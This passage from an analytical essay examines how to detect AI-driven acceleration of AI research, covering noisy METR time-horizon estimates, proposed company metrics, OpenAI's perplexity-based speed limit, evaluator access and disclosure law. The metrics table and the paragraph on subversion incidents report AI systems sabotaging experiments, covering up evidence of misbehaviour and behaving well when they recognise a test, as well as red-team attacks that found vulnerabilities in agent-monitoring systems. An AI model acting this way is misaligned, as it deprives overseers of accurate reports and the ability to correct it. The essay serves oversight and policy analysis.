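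METR's time horizon is a slower alarm because it is less precise. Lee reports that METR's David Rein has stressed how noisy its estimates are. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the time horizon would take more than seven months to rise two standard deviations above the old trend.

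Reporting adds more delay. METR published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, and its review of the August version on 5 November. If detection and review each take about three months, a company whose pace has doubled to 30 points a year gains 15 points before the public sees the review.

### What companies could report

Data from inside companies could shorten the delay. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics in a paper for GovAI to track how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. The table lists who could collect each metric and one way it could mislead. The paper itself points out most of these weaknesses.

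| Metric | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Companies and outside testers | Companies leave out weak results |
| AI compared with people and with mixed teams | Companies and research groups | The choice of tasks favours one side |
| Share of staged sabotage that monitoring catches | Companies | Real sabotage is harder to spot |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Companies and outside testers | Models recognise the test and behave well |
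| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Companies and research groups | Gains from larger training runs look like better algorithms |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Companies, using outsiders' questions | People misjudge their own gains |
| AI's role in major decisions | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments | Researchers play down AI's role |
| Researchers' use of time | Companies, using tracking software | Time shifts because priorities change |
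| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Companies | A quick glance counts as a review |
| AI subversion incidents | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments | A narrow definition keeps the count low |
| Number and performance of researchers | Companies, or outsiders using public profiles | Hiring continues until AI can do the last tasks |
| Compute by type of use | Companies, or outsiders making estimates | Companies label the same work differently |
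| Capital share of research spending | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments | Chip prices change |
| What AI may do without approval | Companies | Staff approve requests without checking them |

The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on compute. It should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it can also rise for other reasons, such as higher chip prices. A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff has a capital share of 80 per cent. If chips become 50 per cent more expensive and the company buys as many as before, the share rises to 86 per cent without any automation. Figures on how the company uses its compute would help to show whether AI agents are doing more of the research.

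In a subversion incident, an AI tries to undermine research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding its own misbehaviour. Companies will miss some of these incidents. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. METR also warned that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record what these systems do as critical security infrastructure. A low count of incidents is therefore only weak reassurance, though a rising count is still a reason for concern.

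Combining metrics makes them harder to misread. If AI is playing a larger part in major decisions, that may be less of a concern when defects in its work are becoming rarer, but oversight is probably falling behind when they are becoming more common.

Companies may exaggerate how much they have automated to attract investors, or understate it for fear of regulation. Outside groups can design the surveys and collect the answers, which makes selective reporting harder.

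Many of the metrics record automation that has already happened, and a small increase in automation can matter a great deal once AI does nearly all the work. By Amdahl's law, if AI does its share of the work almost instantly, raising that share from 50 to 60 per cent increases the speed of research from 2 to 2.5 times the original. Raising the share from 98 to 99 per cent increases the speed from 50 to 100 times the original.

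### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their progress using a measure his company already tracks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, calls for developers to disclose how well their models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Developers would agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and would not exceed them until they could monitor AI better.

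A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Testers run it on text it hasn't trained on and calculate

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the token that came next)

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50 per cent in one place and 12.5 per cent in another, the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities is 1.39. Perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

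OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics that the company had been posing for more than a year. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the later model. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

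The measure has two advantages as an alarm. Developers can calculate it before they release a model or test it on particular tasks. It also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on compute alone would miss. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

However, perplexity measures only the gains from pretraining. Models become much more capable when they reason in writing before answering, but this doesn't lower their perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The ECI began rising faster in 2024, within that period, so an alarm based on OpenAI's perplexity alone would have missed the clearest trend break in the public data. A company that had reached an agreed perplexity limit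 could also keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

Comparing models from different companies is difficult because the companies divide text into tokens differently. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.8 and tokens of four bytes on average predicts text as well as one with 1.0 and tokens of five bytes. Dividing log-perplexity by the average number of bytes per token solves this, but companies also need a common test set. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens. Other developers would need a new test set that nobody had trained on.

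Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. If the lowest possible score were 0.6, a fall from 1.0 to 0.8 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a further fall to 0.7 would remove half of what remained. Progress could therefore appear to slow while each small gain became more important. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's published curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

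Perplexity can't show what caused an acceleration either. Pachocki attributes most of OpenAI's steep improvement in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Both could be right, because the companies differ and Pachocki's explanation covers only pretraining. A limit on perplexity would slow pretraining whatever caused the acceleration, which is useful while the causes are in dispute.

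The proposal is far from a working agreement. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters, that the proposal doesn't specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki gives one example of such a milestone, a successor to today's tools for monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

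### The same data, different conclusions

Better data may not settle how dangerous an acceleration is, because experts disagree about how automation works. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants expected AI to take over more and more research, with each gain speeding up the next. Others expected the same growth in automation but thought its results would be too small to sustain further gains. Still others expected a few tasks that are hard to automate to hold back the rest, or expected people to keep finding new kinds of work that AI couldn't yet do.

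Both sceptics and people who expect rapid AI progress can explain away evidence against their view. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a lack of general intelligence, while people who expect rapid progress blame poor software that developers will soon fix. If AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect rapid progress see the start of explosive growth in capabilities, while sceptics reply that the easy tasks came first.

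Suppose the share of research that AI leads at a company rises to 60 per cent. An expert who had put the chance of an explosion at 60 per cent thinks this rise is twice as likely before an explosion as before a plateau, and so raises the estimate to 75 per cent. A sceptic who started at 10 per cent thinks the rise is equally likely in both cases and stays there. Their disagreement grows from 50 to 65 percentage points, although both have reasoned correctly from their assumptions.

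Evidence is more useful when experts have predicted different results. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and setting research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy. They also suggest checking whether people keep taking on new kinds of research work as AI takes over the old kinds, which would support the view that people will remain necessary.

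The experts can agree on modest measures without agreeing on a probability. With the loss figures used earlier, anyone who puts the chance of dangerous acceleration between 5 and 30 per cent should support an investigation but not yet a halt.

### Who can see what

Members of the public can test released models, read company accounts and estimate how much compute a developer uses. They usually can't test unreleased models or see who found the improvements behind them. Those models may be the first to show an acceleration.

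Evaluators inside a company can see much more. By mid-October 2026, Anthropic had given six METR researchers the same access as employees, an arrangement separate from the investigation METR published in November. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist John Strand welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners.

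Krell's objection applies even more to a company that is speeding up, because the same six people would have more experiments and code to read. More money alone would not solve this quickly, because evaluators are hard to hire. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR received funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to find enough researchers.

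METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Assessing whole companies suits the study of acceleration because a company's research may depend on several models it has never released. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes more direct access to confidential information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR planned a similar assessment for late 2026 and wants the whole industry to accept regular outside assessments of how companies use AI internally.

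An auditor typically checks whether a company follows written rules. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Auditors working under the accord or state laws will learn little about acceleration unless the rules require companies to measure it. A company could pass an audit of its security and incident reporting while its research doubled in speed.

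Regulators can compare companies and, if the law allows it, demand evidence that a company would prefer to withhold. They could tell whether the whole industry is speeding up or one company is just catching up with its rivals, which an evaluator inside a single company can't easily do. But they need staff who understand the evidence, and they would hire from the same small group of experts that METR hires from.

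### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to covering AI-driven research. As Chan, Padarath and colleagues explain, it requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state, normally every three months. But a developer can describe its approach without revealing how much of its research AI carries out or whether its models are improving faster.

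The European Union requires developers to disclose some information about the compute behind certain models. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues reported that neither the California law nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI revealed much about how far companies had automated their research. They added that EU law may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

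Employees could fill some of the gaps. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous acceleration may be legal. The California law gives employees of leading AI companies some additional protection.

Toner and colleagues suggest that companies give the government detailed figures and the public a more general report. The American government already has voluntary partnerships with AI companies through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it could use the Defense Production Act to demand information. Some workshop participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information with agencies informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal requirements could make companies more guarded by giving their lawyers more say over what to share. A fixed list of indicators could also become outdated while companies were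 still legally required to report them.

### How much to disclose

Rivals could use some of the information that makes an alarm easier to check. An outsider who knows which training method caused an acceleration can judge whether it will continue, but a competitor with the same information can copy the method.

Growth rates and other summary figures help rivals less. OpenAI acknowledged that its perplexity scores would give competitors a clearer picture of its position but published them anyway. In Mowshowitz's article, Nathan Calvin argues that this shows such figures can't be very commercially sensitive, and calls on Anthropic to release its own. Anthropic may face legal obstacles for now, because the quiet period after its share sale runs until 14 December. It may also worry that investors would sue over figures missing from its prospectus.

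Even summary figures can speed up a race. A company that learns that AI has doubled a rival's pace has a reason to spend more on AI agents, even if it learns nothing about how the rival uses them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive metrics confidentially and perhaps publish only industry averages. Averages offer limited protection when there are few companies. If three companies have an average capital share of 60 per cent, one with a share of 50 per cent can work out that the other two average 65 per cent.

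Publishing later would protect companies better, but a warning that arrives six months late may be useless. Evaluators and regulators could receive the figures immediately, including those for unreleased models. The public could see the growth rates soon afterwards, and the technical evidence only once rivals can gain little from it. Until then, the public would have to trust the evaluators, but afterwards it could check whether they had been right.
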